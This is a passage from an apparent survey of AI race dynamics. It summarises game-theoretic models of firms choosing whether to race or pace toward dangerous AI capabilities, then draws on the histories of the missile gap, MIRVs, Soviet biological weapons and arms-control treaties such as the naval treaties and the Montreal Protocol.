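The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, so they cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment, and ask whether the firms could slow down together without a government forcing them to.

Each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. The firms cannot speed it up. What matters is *D*, the distance of the more capable firm above the threshold. If *D* is zero or less, there is no danger. Above the threshold, a disaster arrives at the hazard rate

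λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D)

where λ₀ is a possible jump in danger at the threshold and φ(*D*) is a part that stays level or grows with distance. A firm that pauses above the threshold remains dangerous until safety catches up. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

Until then, a firm with capability *A*₁ and a rival at *A*₂ earns profits at the rate e^(αA₁ − βA₂). A firm's own progress raises its profits more than its rival's progress lowers them (α > β), so both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate *r*.

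"Pacing" in this model means keeping exactly to the threshold, at speed *g*. It is slower growth, not a halt. If two firms start level with each other and with the threshold, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) a year when both pace and at α − β when both race. Racing also exposes them to disaster. Fudenberg and Koh summarise that exposure in one number, the effective hazard λ*, which is the constant hazard that would reduce the value of racing by as much as the real, changing one does. Per unit of starting profit, the two courses are worth:

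Pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

Racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ*)

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger, that is, when

λ* ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. If *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2, profits grow by 20 per cent a year in a race and 10 per cent at the safe pace, so pacing pays once the effective hazard reaches 0.1 a year.

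A constant hazard of 0.1 means about a 10 per cent chance of disaster in the first year and 63 per cent within ten years. Two firms that cared only about profit would both choose to race at any hazard below this, even if each trusted the other completely. The cause of the race would then be an externality rather than a coordination failure, because the firms would be getting what they wanted. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that took the harm to society into account would be more willing to pace.

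### When pacing can last

Pacing also requires that neither firm gain by breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for equilibria in which each firm's plan depends only on current capabilities and the safety threshold, and neither firm could do better by changing its plan, whatever position they are in. They compare two plans. Under the racing plan, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing plan, firms that are level keep to the threshold, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it.

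The two cutoffs below are theirs. The numbers add the assumption that α is 0.5 and β is 0.3.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Which plans are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.1 a year | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.1 to 0.25 a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 0.25 a year | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the one derived above. Any firm can get at least the value of a joint race by racing, so no pacing arrangement that gives a firm less can last.

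The upper cutoff comes from the case of a leader whose rival always races. If the leader slows to the safe speed, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α and avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. In joint pacing, it would get some of that growth back because its rival would slow too. It gets none back from a rival that always races, so the danger must be greater for slowing alone to be worthwhile.

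Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, as in the assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. If both then pace, the slowdown leads to lasting safety. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for only a brief period of safety, and it earns 0.3396 instead of the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start. This middle region has width (1 − *g*)β, so expectations matter over a wider range of dangers when each firm's progress reduces the other's profits more.

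The threat of a permanent race can also keep the firms at the safe pace. Each firm keeps to that pace as long as the other does, and after any breach both race forever. This works whenever the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff and pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing. Such a threat was impossible in the two-developer game because each side chose only once.

Faster safety progress and greater patience both help. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example lowers the cutoffs to 0.04 and 0.1. But the pacing plan fails when firms are already too far above the threshold. They would have to stop for a long time while the danger continued, so they prefer to keep racing.

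The model leaves out firms' own safety research, and nobody has measured α, β or the hazard for real developers. Its cutoffs are therefore better evidence about which changes help than about whether today's companies would race.

### Hidden capabilities

Fudenberg and Koh account for unreleased models by assuming a lag *L* between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can race for a time *L* before its rival notices and reacts. By then the firm has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which the rival cannot close because neither can go faster than full speed.

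Between the two cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers used above, a constant hazard and a discount rate of 0.3 a year, the longest lag that still allows pacing is:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 22 months |
| 0.20 | 4.6 years |

Secrecy is most damaging where pacing was already only slightly better than racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator who works inside the company. They assume that a hidden model creates no risk until its release. Their calculations would change if it could cause a disaster inside the laboratory.

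This is compatible with *Racing to the Precipice*, where information makes things worse, because the teams in that model can respond to what they learn only by choosing how much risk to take. Firms with other ways to respond may use the same information to check that a rival is keeping its word.

Even then, transparency has limits. In an earlier model, Fudenberg and Koh (*Racing to Ruin*, 2026) study firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, the race ends by the time the danger outweighs the profit from a further advance. If the firms learn too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race forever, in which case disaster is certain.

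They also allow for doubt about whether the rival is the kind of firm that would ever stop. With little trust, both firms always race. With moderate trust, either racing forever or stopping at once can be an equilibrium. Faster detection can at first make matters worse here, because each firm may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Stopping first becomes attractive again only when detection is fast enough.

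### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, and the first to do so ends the game. The AI is worth *V* if it is safe, which happens with probability π, and deploying it costs *I*. If it is unsafe, each player suffers a loss of *D*. The loser's share of the prize is *S*, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The payoffs are:

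Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines. When a player compares leading with following, it cancels out, and leading is better whenever *V* is greater than

I/((1 − 2S)π)

However terrible the disaster, it has no effect on this threshold.

Suppose *S* is 0, π is 0.8, *I* is 10, *D* is 200 and *V* is 40. The leader expects to lose 18 and the follower expects to lose 40, so each would rather lead. If *D* doubles to 400, the expected losses rise to 58 and 80, and leading is still better by 22.

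Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which players deploy despite an expected loss. In this example, a player prefers leading to following when the prize is above 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 62.5. Doubling *D* raises the second threshold to 112.5 but doesn't change the first, so a greater danger widens the region. For the same reason, Tan expects that a limited AI disaster would not stop the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

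The pressure is even stronger if each player thinks it is more careful than its rival. In the example, a player who believes its own AI would be safe with probability 0.8, and its rival's with probability 0.7, has an additional reason to go first worth 0.1 × *D*, or 20. This "saviour premium" grows with the danger, so the people most worried about disaster may be the most eager to win.

### What the disagreement turns on

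Tan's comparison leaves out the case where neither player deploys. He assumes that the rival will accelerate once a race has begun, so the only question is who goes first. If both could wait, and waiting were worth 0 to each, a player who was sure the other would wait would not deploy, because deploying would mean a loss of 18.

As in the two-developer game, a greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain, provided that restraint by one side can lead to restraint by the other. In the example, waiting is the better choice if the player thinks the chance that its rival will also wait is above 55 per cent. Raising *D* to 400 lowers that threshold to 27.5 per cent. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which cooperation becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first.

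His contrast with nuclear weapons depends on the same assumption. He finds that the fear of destruction deters a first nuclear strike because a state that waits survives, but he assumes that a state that waits in the AI race will face its rival's AI.

Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that firms watch each other and can change speed, but they agree with Tan about one case. If a rival will never slow down, a firm that is level with it or behind it cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival sets the frontier. The firm would only lose profits, so it races. So even a very high hazard does not guarantee that firms that are level will stop racing. A leader, however, can reduce the danger by slowing down, at least until the other firm catches up.

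The other main difference between the models is the prize. Fudenberg and Koh's race has no finishing line, and a firm that falls behind still earns something. Tan's race ends with one deployment, which leaves the loser with almost nothing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) falls between the two, giving a country that loses safely a payoff of 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. It argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

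Today's market, in which several companies sell one AI model after another, is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's description. It would move towards Tan's if developers came to believe that the next advance would settle the contest permanently, because they would then be in a final round, where North thought cooperation was hard. Which description applies may therefore depend on developers' beliefs about the technology as well as on the technology itself.

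### How much slower a common rule might be

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories that divide their computing power between research, safety and customers during a "takeoff period". This period begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A disaster at any laboratory ruins all three. When the laboratories race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4 per cent.

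The racing figures are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then adjusted the strength of the competition until the laboratories in the model chose to race at that speed. The model's contribution is to separate two reasons for racing. One is an externality, because each laboratory counts only its own share of the damage its speed might cause. The other is the contest for commercial leadership. The contest explains about 65 per cent of the gap in risk, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the causes. That share falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

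Rules about the share of computing power devoted to safety achieve less in this model than rules about speed. Raising that share from 5 to 25 per cent at every laboratory would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 per cent if they kept racing. Restraint by one laboratory also achieves little. Its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit of applying the same limit to all three.

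## Histories of nuclear and biological weapons races

Historians give three main explanations for arms races. The first is reaction, in which a state arms because its rival does, as in Richardson's equations. The second is domestic interests, because armed services, companies and politicians gain from a build-up. The third is technological momentum, in which engineers keep improving weapons whether or not there is demand for the improvements. Herring and Buzan (1998), in *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics*, model reaction and domestic interests and then try to combine them. Their book reworks Buzan's 1987 textbook, which also treated a "technological imperative" as a separate cause, but the later book has no separate model of it.

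Each explanation suggests a different remedy. Inspections can reassure two governments that fear each other, but they will not satisfy an air force that wants more bombers. If new weapons come mainly from laboratories, a treaty that limits what armies may deploy comes too late, and governments would have to limit research.

The explanations also lead to different predictions. If states react to each other, a build-up should slow when the rival stops. If domestic interests drive the build-up, it should continue even if the rival stops, and officials' estimates of the threat should follow their budgets. If technology drives it, new weapons should appear as soon as someone can make them, and the justifications should come later.

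A single case can show that one of these things happened, but not how often it happens. The best-known cases are well known partly because something went wrong. American archives are also far more open than Soviet ones, so historians know more about quarrels in Washington than about similar ones in Moscow.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. For the next four years many Americans believed that it was pulling far ahead in missiles, and so did most of their intelligence agencies. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a once-secret CIA history, compared the forecasts of February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have:

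| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Joint forecast of the agencies | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force's own forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

The Army and Navy expected the Soviet Union to have only about 50 missiles in mid-1961, which was still more than ten times the actual number. According to *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study by former CIA analysts Bird and Bird, the United States was ahead by 1961 and probably as early as 1959.

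The study reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, who traces the forecasts to an earlier mistake about bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 long-range Bison bombers. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed and that the Soviets would soon open a second factory. The official estimate in 1956 was that the Soviet Union would have 500 bombers within four or five years.

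CIA economists then looked at the numbers on the bombers' tails. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14 and in 20 to 24, but none ending in 15 to 19. The factory was evidently building in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed batches of ten. After Sputnik, the agencies dropped the bomber forecast, but by Kaplan's account Air Force analysts changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number 500. That was roughly the number American planners thought the Soviets would need for a surprise attack.

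The Air Force had the most to gain from a high estimate of Soviet missile numbers, because a large Soviet force justified a large American one and a bigger share of the defence budget. The armed services did their own intelligence work on Soviet forces at the time, so the service that wanted to build missiles was also the main authority on how many it had to match. When the expected missiles were not found, officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and ICBMs, gave briefings claiming that the Soviets had hidden them in barn silos and medieval monasteries. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so their low estimates also served their own interests.

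The clearest example of the contractors' role is Thomas Lanphier, a former Air Force colonel who worked for Convair, the maker of the Atlas ICBM. In August 1958 he told Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, that Dulles's staff were misleading him about the number of Soviet missile tests. A committee confirmed the CIA's count of six. Lanphier objected that Convair needed at least twenty tests before a missile was ready, so six could not be enough for the hundred missiles the Soviets were expected to have within a year or two. His reasoning was sound, but it should have led him to doubt the forecast of a hundred missiles, as Dulles's staff eventually did.

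Lanphier had come with Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former secretary of the Air Force who hoped to be president. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that attacking President Eisenhower over missiles suited every Democrat with that ambition, and John F. Kennedy consistently misdescribed the trend. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, rejects the common excuse that nobody told Kennedy the truth until he took office, and Military Wiki dates a CIA briefing on the rival estimates to July 1960, four months before the election. Eisenhower had doubted the gap from the start, but he never told Congress about the U-2 spy planes whose photographs helped justify his doubts.

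The Air Force, a contractor and several politicians benefited from the error, but that doesn't prove they caused it. The CIA didn't sell missiles, and its forecasts were also much too high. In August 1959 Dulles consulted a panel that included men from Hughes Aircraft, Sylvania and the missile programmes of all three services. They had commercial and professional reasons to find a Soviet crash programme, but they reported that the Soviet pace was "deliberate", because they had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by that summer and had seen only 15.

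Americans also had honest grounds for fear. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced in February 1959 that mass production of ICBMs had begun, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. He was bluffing, as his government had decided to deploy only a few of its clumsy first missiles. But it kept testing them, and the analysts read the tests as preparation for a large force. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a draft talking paper, concedes that the agencies' estimates contributed to the scare but blames mainly the Soviet successes of 1957, a view that an agency defending its record would be likely to favour. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and judged the ICBM programme more accurately, so the evidence did not compel the American estimates. But the British estimated shorter-range missiles badly, so their assumptions about ICBMs may have been lucky.

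The best evidence for the influence of domestic interests comes from September 1961, by which time American satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union. The agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961) and forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, a range that included the true number. The Air Force's intelligence chief still insisted that the Soviets already had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963. Fear and poor information explain why everyone was wrong in 1960, but not why the Air Force's estimate stayed so much higher than the other agencies' once it had the new photographs.

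The estimates were finally corrected by information that the Air Force's interest in its budget could not distort, because it was controlled by an agency that bought no missiles. A government that relied on its own AI companies to tell it how close their foreign rivals were would lack such a source.

The correction did not end the build-up. After Sputnik the United States had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes, and it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. A later estimate published by the State Department put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964, more than double the number a year earlier. The dates fit two explanations for this growth. It may have been a reaction to the American lead, or it may have followed from the completion of a lighter missile, which analysts in 1961 had already predicted would raise Soviet numbers.

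The missile gap was also not typical of American forecasting. Wohlstetter found that later forecasts of Soviet deployments were nearly always too low, and says that this underestimation lasted far longer than the missile gap, which lasted about three years. He adds that American spending on strategic forces fell steeply from its 1956–61 level, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that exaggerated threats kept pushing it up. But a former Eisenhower aide argued in The New York Review of Books that alarmists had consistently exaggerated the Soviet threat for twenty years. Wohlstetter's counts are better evidence about numbers of launchers than a general impression is, but he had himself written an influential article on the danger of a Soviet surprise attack in 1959, as an analyst at the RAND Corporation. Kaplan reports that RAND, which worked for the Air Force, received hardly any figures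 except the Air Force's. Its analysts thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against a Soviet attack with only 150 missiles.

### Eisenhower's two warnings

In January 1961, in his last message to Congress, Eisenhower called the bomber gap a fiction and said that the missile gap looked like another. In his farewell address five days later, on 17 January, he observed that the United States had never before had a permanent arms industry, and that three and a half million people now worked directly in defence. He thought the country needed both the industry and the armed forces, but he warned against the unwarranted influence of what he called the "military-industrial complex", "whether sought or unsought". Those last words matter for the malfunction account because they cover harmful influence that nobody intended, such as the distortion of a budget by thousands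 of people who sincerely believe in their own product.

The less famous half of Eisenhower's warning was about researchers. He said that government contracts were replacing curiosity as the main reason for research, and that public policy might become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". The physicist Herbert York, who had run the Pentagon's research under Eisenhower, later recalled that when he asked whom the president had in mind, Eisenhower named Wernher von Braun, the rocket engineer, and Edward Teller, who had championed the hydrogen bomb.

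Weapons manufacturers mainly want more orders for what they already make, while weapons laboratories need a reason to design something new. The bomber and missile gaps are good examples of the pressure manufacturers exert. Multiple-warhead missiles are a better test of whether laboratories created demand for their own inventions.

### Several warheads on one missile

A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, is one of several warheads that a single missile can send to separate targets. The missile carries a small manoeuvring stage, called a bus, that turns and releases each warhead on its own course. The United States put MIRVs on its land-based Minuteman III missiles in 1970 and on its submarine missiles in 1971. The Soviet Union did the same with its land-based missiles in 1975 and its submarine missiles in 1978.

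MIRVs made it more tempting to strike first because one missile could destroy several silos. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. One side fires half its missiles. If each carries one warhead, they destroy about 400 silos, leaving the attacker with 500 missiles and the defender with 600. If each carries three, the attacker has 1,500 warheads to fire, enough to aim two at half the silos and one at the rest. The attacker still has 500 missiles left, but the defender has only about 120. Missiles on submarines at sea would survive in both cases, so neither side could count on escaping retaliation. The Russian analysts Alexei Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin nevertheless judge, in a chapter summarised in South Asian Voices' *SAV Review Series*, that MIRVs profoundly harmed stability between the superpowers and contributed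 to their arms race.

The official reason for MIRVs was that the Soviet Union was building missile defences around Moscow, which American planners feared it might extend to the whole country. A missile that releases several warheads can overwhelm a defence with a limited number of interceptors. York accepted that defences provoked new weapons but described the process differently. In a passage that Arms Control Wonk's *The Wisdom of Herb York* reprints, he wrote that any missile defence presents a technical challenge to the designers of the offence, who usually answer with something more complex, expensive and deadly. He was worried enough to appear before a Senate subcommittee in April 1970, and *Herbert York's statement to Subcommittee on Arms Control, under Senate Foreign Relations* (York, 1970) discusses missile defence and MIRVs together.

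York's book *Race to Oblivion*, published the same year, put more of the blame on technology. He wrote that the technological side of the arms race "has a life of its own ...". He also gave examples of decisions that involved little military reasoning. He and the others who chose the yield of the Atlas missile's warhead settled on one megaton largely because a million is a round number, and the warhead's weight then helped determine the missile's size.

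MIRVs fit his account in some ways. The bus was a modest step beyond rocket stages that could already release more than one satellite, and Ted Greenwood found in *Making the MIRV* (1975) that several groups of engineers had the idea at about the same time in the early 1960s. But there was also demand for the invention, and Greenwood describes how almost everyone involved found a use for it. Air Force officers wanted to hit more targets, while the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted to stop buying more missiles and could offer more warheads instead. With so many supporters, the programme did not depend on any one justification. In 1972 a treaty limited missile defences so strictly that the original argument for MIRVs lost most of its force, but the United States kept deploying them. If Soviet defences had been the only cause, the programme should at least have slowed down.

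NIPP maintains that American programmes since the 1960s have been reactions to Soviet and other foreign arms, and approves of the strategist Colin Gray's decision to put the Soviets first in the title of his 1976 book, *The Soviet-American Arms Race*. York thought that American decisions had usually set the pace. The United States deployed MIRVs five years before the Soviet Union did, which supports York in this case. NIPP could reply that the Soviet defences came earlier, and the argument would then be about what prompted those defences.

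The best test of York's stronger claim is *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's history of missile guidance, which is based largely on interviews with the people who built it. MIRVs threaten silos only if they are accurate, and American missiles became steadily more accurate over several decades. MacKenzie found that the guidance engineers did help create the demand for accuracy. Charles Stark Draper, who ran the leading guidance laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent years persuading officers and officials that they needed more accuracy than they had asked for.

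But the engineers could not keep improving accuracy without buyers who wanted it. The Navy bought less accurate missiles at first because it planned to use them against cities. Airlines bought closely related navigation equipment, found that an error of about a mile for each hour of flight was good enough, and then sought lower costs and better reliability. If accuracy had improved regardless of what buyers wanted, airliner navigation should have kept getting more accurate too. MacKenzie concludes that a technology keeps moving in one direction when engineers and their customers expect it to and invest accordingly, which makes the expectation come true. On this evidence, York was right that laboratories promoted their own products, but "a life of its own" overstates the technology's independence from the buyers who paid for it.

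The laboratories had often begun as a reaction to foreign events. Herbert York, who helped start the Livermore weapons laboratory and was its first director, calls it one of the consequences of the Korean War in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Herbert York, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986). The war ended in 1953, but Livermore went on designing warheads, including some for MIRVs. A rival's behaviour can therefore lead a state to create an institution that later pushes for weapons for its own reasons, which may be why Herring and Buzan try to relate their two models instead of choosing between them.

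### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins for use as weapons. The treaty provided no inspectors. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's sponsors, had a veto. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and thought they had little military use, so it saw little to lose from a weak agreement.

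The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe the programme in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), which draws on interviews with people who worked in it. In the early 1970s the government set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise while secretly developing weapons from plague, anthrax, smallpox and other diseases. Biopreparat and the military's own institutes eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and without inspections nobody could establish the cause until after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

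Some of the pressure for the new programme came from scientists. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, told political and military leaders that new methods of altering genes could produce far more dangerous weapons. Soviet biology was badly behind because the state had suppressed genetics for decades, and military money offered a way to rebuild it. Their influence was close to what Eisenhower feared from a scientific elite, though the Soviet Union had no private arms industry. The new methods provided the opportunity, but American biologists had them too, and their government did not use them to build weapons.

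Many Soviet officials also believed that the Americans were cheating. They doubted that a great power would simply give up a weapon, and they suspected that the 1969 renunciation was a trick. American intelligence may have encouraged this suspicion. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has written that American agencies used double agents to pass Moscow false reports of a continuing secret programme, apparently hoping that the Soviets would waste money responding. The effect of these reports is uncertain because the relevant Soviet archives are closed.

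The Soviet belief in a hidden American biological weapons programme may have been a cause of the Soviet programme or only an excuse for it. Managers at Biopreparat had careers to protect, and the supposed American programme was the best justification for their work. The case refutes the simplest version of the reaction theory, in which a state responds to what its rival really has, because the Soviet Union continued its programme for years after the United States had ended its own. The case fits both a version in which states respond to what they imagine their rivals have and an explanation based on domestic interests. The surviving evidence does not show how much weight each deserves.

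Inspections would have tested the Soviet belief and made the Soviet programme harder to hide. They might still have failed, because a plant that makes vaccines can also make anthrax, and inspectors would have had to judge what the equipment was for. Inspectors of a large data centre would face the same problem. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s drafting an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch determined cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and American defensive research.

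Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, spent more than fifteen years developing biological weapons to match an American programme he believed still existed. In December 1991 he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation. He writes in his memoir *Biohazard* that the visit convinced him the United States had no programme left, and he resigned soon afterwards.

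## Histories of agreements that limited weapons and dangerous products

Rivals do sometimes give up useful technologies, although people who think nobody can slow AI down often argue that they never do. Governments have scrapped battleships, destroyed whole classes of missile and almost eliminated a family of industrial chemicals. But they failed to control the atomic bomb when only one country had it, and several treaties that worked for years have since collapsed.

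### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand them over to an international authority. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the offer to a State Department report by a group of consultants that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants thought inspectors alone could not stop a country from diverting material to weapons, so they wanted a United Nations body to own every uranium mine and every dangerous nuclear plant. It would spread its plants across many countries so that, if the agreement broke down, none of them would be far behind. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the first bombs were designed, the plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

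Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, made it harsher. He wanted violators punished swiftly, possibly by atomic attack, with no right of veto. The Soviet Union would begin by submitting to a survey of its resources, while the United States would keep its bombs until the last stage. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets had only their uranium and the secrecy of their research to bargain with, and that the Americans were asking to see both before deciding whether to continue. The Soviet counter-proposal reversed the order by requiring every country to destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws.

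In December 1946, ten countries voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949, and the combined American and Soviet arsenal grew from fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed for any of several reasons. Stalin was committed to a Soviet bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, so they saw little need to trade it away. Inspections were also a problem because inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would have learned where American bombers should strike.

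In a disarmed world, a few hidden bombs could have decided a war, so cheating would have brought an extremely large advantage. For the same reason, a limit of zero never holds in Fearon's model of arming. The United States and the Soviet Union were also very unequal, and any order of stages favoured one of them. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equal powers would have found it easier to reach a bargain, but doubt that better policymaking alone could have secured this one. Their evidence is stronger on American motives than on Soviet ones, because historians have written much less about the Soviet side.

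### Battleships and cruisers

Five naval powers accepted limits after the First World War. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop building battleships and battlecruisers. He also named existing ships to be scrapped, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Voters were tired of military spending, and a history published by the U.S. Navy says that the British, French and Italian governments expected a deal to benefit them at home. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted limits on his fleet because the Americans would have to shrink theirs, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

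The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 set the capital ship tonnage of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy in the ratio 5:5:3:1.66:1.66. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* describes how the admirals on the US Navy's General Board protested in vain against a plan that allowed about half the tonnage they had proposed.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 provided no inspectors. Each government told the others the size of every new ship, and naval attachés watched the shipyards. Battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, so a government that secretly built an extra one would have gained little before rivals could respond. Understating a ship's weight was easier than hiding the ship. When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British dockyard discovered that she was well over the treaty's weight limit.

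A bigger problem was the ships that the treaty hardly restricted. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* explains that cruisers, destroyers and submarines could not exceed 10,000 tons, but each navy could have as many as it liked. According to the publisher's description of *Warships After Washington* (Pen and Sword Books), the treaty effectively stopped new battleships for a decade and shifted the emphasis to large cruisers. This hurt Britain, which wanted seventy cruisers to police its empire but, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, could not afford that many at the new size.

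The Washington Naval Treaty did not limit total cruiser tonnage, which the blog Naval Gazing (2019) considers its most notable gap. President Coolidge called a conference at Geneva in 1927 to close the gap, but it failed, and relations between Britain and the United States reached their lowest point of the period, according to an Oxford thesis by Hall (1982). The London treaty of 1930 limited cruisers as well. It allowed Japan 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers and 70 per cent in light ones, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*. Japan resented its lower status and refused to renew the treaties, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

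EBSCO's account adds that the naval race that followed helped trigger the Second World War. But Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931, while the limits were in force, so its ambitions may explain both the end of the treaties and the war. The treaties restrained battleship building for fourteen years, and the cruisers that navies built instead cost far less.

### Chemicals that destroy ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. About two dozen countries signed at first and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They later agreed to phase them out completely, and every member of the United Nations has joined.

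The United States, one of the largest producers of CFCs, had reason to cut them whatever other countries did. Ozone protection was therefore not a prisoner's dilemma for the United States, even though each country benefits from the others' cuts. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites American government estimates that unilateral cuts would bring the country benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mainly by preventing skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion.

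Substitutes made the cuts in CFCs cheap, but most of them were not ready in 1987. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, had stopped looking for replacements around 1980 because it saw no market for them. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) argues that the prospect of binding limits made companies develop substitutes. A rule can therefore lead companies to develop the products that make compliance affordable.

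The Montreal Protocol also penalised countries that stayed out by barring members from buying CFCs from them and, later, from selling CFCs to them. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that, because of these penalties, staying out cost more than joining once most countries had joined. A fund set up in 1990 paid for poorer countries to switch to substitutes, and China and India joined soon afterwards.

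Governments report their own production, and scientists sample the air independently. In 2018 the air samples showed that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2013. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The breach took about five years to discover, but the violators had gained only cheaper insulating foam. As with the cruisers, the rule also created a new problem, because some of the replacement gases warm the climate strongly. The members agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

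### Intermediate-range missiles

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had aimed hundreds of them at Western Europe, and the United States had answered with missiles that could reach Soviet territory in minutes. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

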